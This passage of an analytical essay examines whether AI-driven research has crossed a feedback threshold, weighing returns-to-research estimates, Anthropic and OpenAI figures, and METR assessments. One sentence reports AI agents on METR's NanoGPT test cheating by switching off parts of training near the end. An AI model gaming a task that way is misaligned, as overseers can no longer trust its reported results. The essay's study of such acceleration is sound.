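| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 13% |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 14% |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 19% |

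A 9 per cent gain per point would be enough to reach the threshold if r takes Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models. If r is at the bottom of their range for computer vision, the gain would have to be 21 per cent. Existing estimates of r are therefore too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

Some estimates of r may be too high because they leave out growth in computing power. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The estimate of 1.07 includes only staff as an input, and staff numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The supply of chips, many of which laboratories use for experiments, has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments account for half of research input and their computing power has grown as fast as the supply of chips, the estimate falls to about 0.90. If chips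 are left out, progress they helped produce is attributed to researchers, and the estimate overstates what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

Efficiency gains may depend on the size of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithms for initial training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the apparent progress would then disappear if training runs stopped growing. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year across all stages of development, which would put r at about 2.1 and lower the requirement to 7 per cent.

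### What the companies count

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But this share doesn't measure uplift. If an engineer used to add 100 lines a day and still adds 100 with Claude writing 80 of them, the engineer produces no more code than before.

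In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Staff also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-postponed tidying of old code.

METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold increase in code could increase research output as a whole. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and a line of code is still as useful, a standard economic formula gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. METR's other formulas also gave more than 2. If half of the code now being added is worthless, the standard formula gives 2.

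Anthropic's figures on supervision come closer to measuring automation. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had taken it over. Anthropic publishes only totals, such as the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1 to 26 per cent. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the other 74 per cent consists of tasks that AI will soon be able to do or tasks that will delay the rest of the research.

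OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it may still have been small in July. It measures how much AI labour OpenAI uses, not how valuable that labour is.

Figures like OpenAI's could still become very informative. A company that spends its research budget sensibly will spend more on whatever adds most to its research, so Cunningham and colleagues use spending to estimate feedback without a survey. From older studies, they infer that one index point is worth as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If r is 1, a one-point gain can then raise total research effort by 15 per cent only if a company spends at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, a share that no laboratory publishes. At the lower end of their range,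 even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.

### Uplift is a level, feedback is a slope

Even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't show how strong the feedback is, because that depends on how much uplift grows as models improve. One laboratory might be four times as productive with AI as without it, whichever recent model its staff use. Better models then add nothing more, so there is no feedback loop. Another laboratory might have an uplift of only 1.2 that grows by a fifth with every index point. It would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition while doing much less research per person than the first.

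Researchers therefore need to measure how uplift changes from one model to the next, and most of the evidence comes from people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. On these figures, uplift rose by 54 per cent in the first year and would rise by 25 per cent in the second. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

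METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the answers don't correspond to any particular notion of uplift. A person might be four times as fast at a task that was never limiting the laboratory's progress.

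Feedback also requires the gain to reach the next model. In Burtsev's terms, only a fraction χ of the benefit gets through testing, integration and training. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. It now has an automated reviewer that would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on its website, according to a retrospective test. If reviewers fall behind, Claude's share of the code could keep rising while χ falls.

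### Research that AI does alone

Another way to measure the loop is to give AI a research problem and see how much progress it makes. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

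Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

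AI has done much worse where people have already worked hard. METR tested models on NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers compete to train as quickly as possible. It calculated how much one can spend on an AI agent before human work becomes better value. The Decoder reports that the limit was a few thousand dollars for the best models, while human work on the project had cost about $250,000 in total. The agents hardly advanced the record, and they sometimes cheated by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

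METR tested no model newer than Claude Opus 4.8, so the result may be out of date. But it is a better guide to the feedback loop than a 52-fold speed-up of unoptimised code. Experts have already worked on a laboratory's own software for years, so AI has to find improvements they missed.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposal 51 per cent of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time when it came from Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than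 the researchers. The improvement between the two models over five months is more informative.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

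The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

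When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that with only public models, one could still see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

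METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 added to the old pace, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

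New training methods are an obvious possible cause of faster progress. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, but found no acceleration on a fourth. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so Epoch AI couldn't separate their effects. This shows that the pace of progress can double without much help from AI systems that do research.

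Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it describes much of the removed evidence as open to several interpretations. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed its analysis of bottlenecks too, so readers have to take these judgements largely on trust.

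The finding is still considerable evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, especially because informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz puts the result several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

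A doubling in the pace of AI progress is weak evidence that the feedback loop has passed its critical point, because a loop well below that point can also double the pace. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the feedback has 9/15, or 60 per cent, of the critical strength, which corresponds to a reproduction number (R) of 0.6. Progress then settles at 1/(1 − R), or 2.5, times the pace it would have without feedback, provided staff and chips keep growing steadily. A loop at 50 per cent of the critical strength would double the pace. A loop above the critical strength would also pass through a doubling, but the pace would then keep rising.

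### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at which the company must take precautions. The company's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the overall speed-up had plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

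In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

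The declaration is therefore partly a forecast by a company that can see its next models. It isn't a report that AI has passed the feedback threshold, since Anthropic's policy concerns only the speed of progress.

### Longer tasks

METR also tracks public models from all the main developers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the length of task AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate now doubles about every 3.6 months. The earlier figure was 131 days, or about 4.3 months, so the pace has risen by roughly 20 per cent, far less than at Anthropic. The comparison with the earlier figure is rough because METR has since added longer and harder tasks.

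The doubling time of AI's time horizon is more reliable than the task lengths used to calculate it. METR gets these lengths by timing skilled people, but some tasks have few human attempts or no successful ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the lengths could move the time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it had.

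A feedback loop above its critical point should make the doubling time keep falling. A drop from 4.3 to 3.6 months is too small to show this, given that the tasks have changed and better training methods could also shorten the doubling time.

Progress on checkable tasks may also overstate progress in research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, the time horizon could double many times while people still decide which experiments to run.

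### Measurements that would help

The table lists results that would make a feedback threshold more or less likely in the near future.

| Measurement | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress while staff and chips grow steadily | It keeps rising | It levels off, for instance at twice the old pace |
| Extra research from each new model | The gain per index point climbs towards the requirement | The gain stays the same or shrinks |
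| Extra research from more AI researchers on the same chips | Nearly in proportion to their number | Very little |
| Share of technical advances that AI produces | It rises along with AI's share of the code | It stays low although AI writes nearly all the code |

METR could repeat its assessment every six months, if Anthropic and other companies agreed. If companies also published figures for their staff and research compute, outsiders could allow for changes in both. Outsiders would also need the training compute of models released since 2024, which companies mostly keep secret. Without it, Cunningham and colleagues can't tell how much of the recent progress comes from better algorithms.

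Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial to measure how much extra research each new model makes possible. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare what they achieve. If the models are two index points apart and the teams with the newer one get 30 per cent more done, the gain per point is about 14 per cent. The trial would have to last long enough for results to matter, and companies may not want to keep half of their researchers on an older model for months.

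A laboratory could also vary how much labour and computing power its teams get. Using human researchers would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI researchers instead. A still cheaper method is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they said that twice the researchers would speed up progress by 10 per cent and twice the compute by 60 per cent, AI labour alone would be unlikely to cause an explosion. Managers' guesses may be no better than their staff's estimates of uplift, but they would at least address how much progress depends on each input.

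Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report the share of research contributions that come from AI and improvements in algorithmic efficiency. They suggest that independent auditors could also receive this information. That would partly address Anthropic's objection to publishing such data, because auditors could see the figures without competitors seeing them. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a contribution. A count that gave a new training method the same weight as a corrected typo would have the same fault as counting lines of code.

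No single result would be conclusive. A gain per point above 15 per cent might be a temporary speed-up that ends once AI has improved the easy parts of the software, and gains that level off could rise again when a new model takes over work that had been a bottleneck. Several years of falling gains while AI does most of the research would be strong evidence against a feedback threshold at present levels of computing power.

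### What about a generality threshold?

These measurements show how much existing kinds of AI contribute to research. They don't test for a generality threshold, which supposedly depends on an ability that existing AI lacks by definition. If Byrnes is right about a new, more brain-like design, the feedback from language models could be at half its critical strength the day before someone gets that design to work.

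The Epoch index doesn't help either, because it combines tests of abilities that researchers already know how to test. METR's experiment with AI-designed tests is more relevant, since designing a good test takes judgement that current models seem to lack. But a score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from success, as the low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 demonstrated. If models begin to produce useful designs, a slow increase from one model to the next would suggest that this kind of judgement improves like other skills. A sudden increase on many unrelated tasks at once would look more like a generality threshold, but researchers would see it only after models had crossed the threshold.

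AI could also cross one of the two thresholds without crossing the other. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. AI might become so good at optimising software that its own development accelerates, but remain mediocre at running a hospital or a company because suitable data is lacking. A laboratory could then measure feedback well above the critical strength and still not know whether general ability was close.
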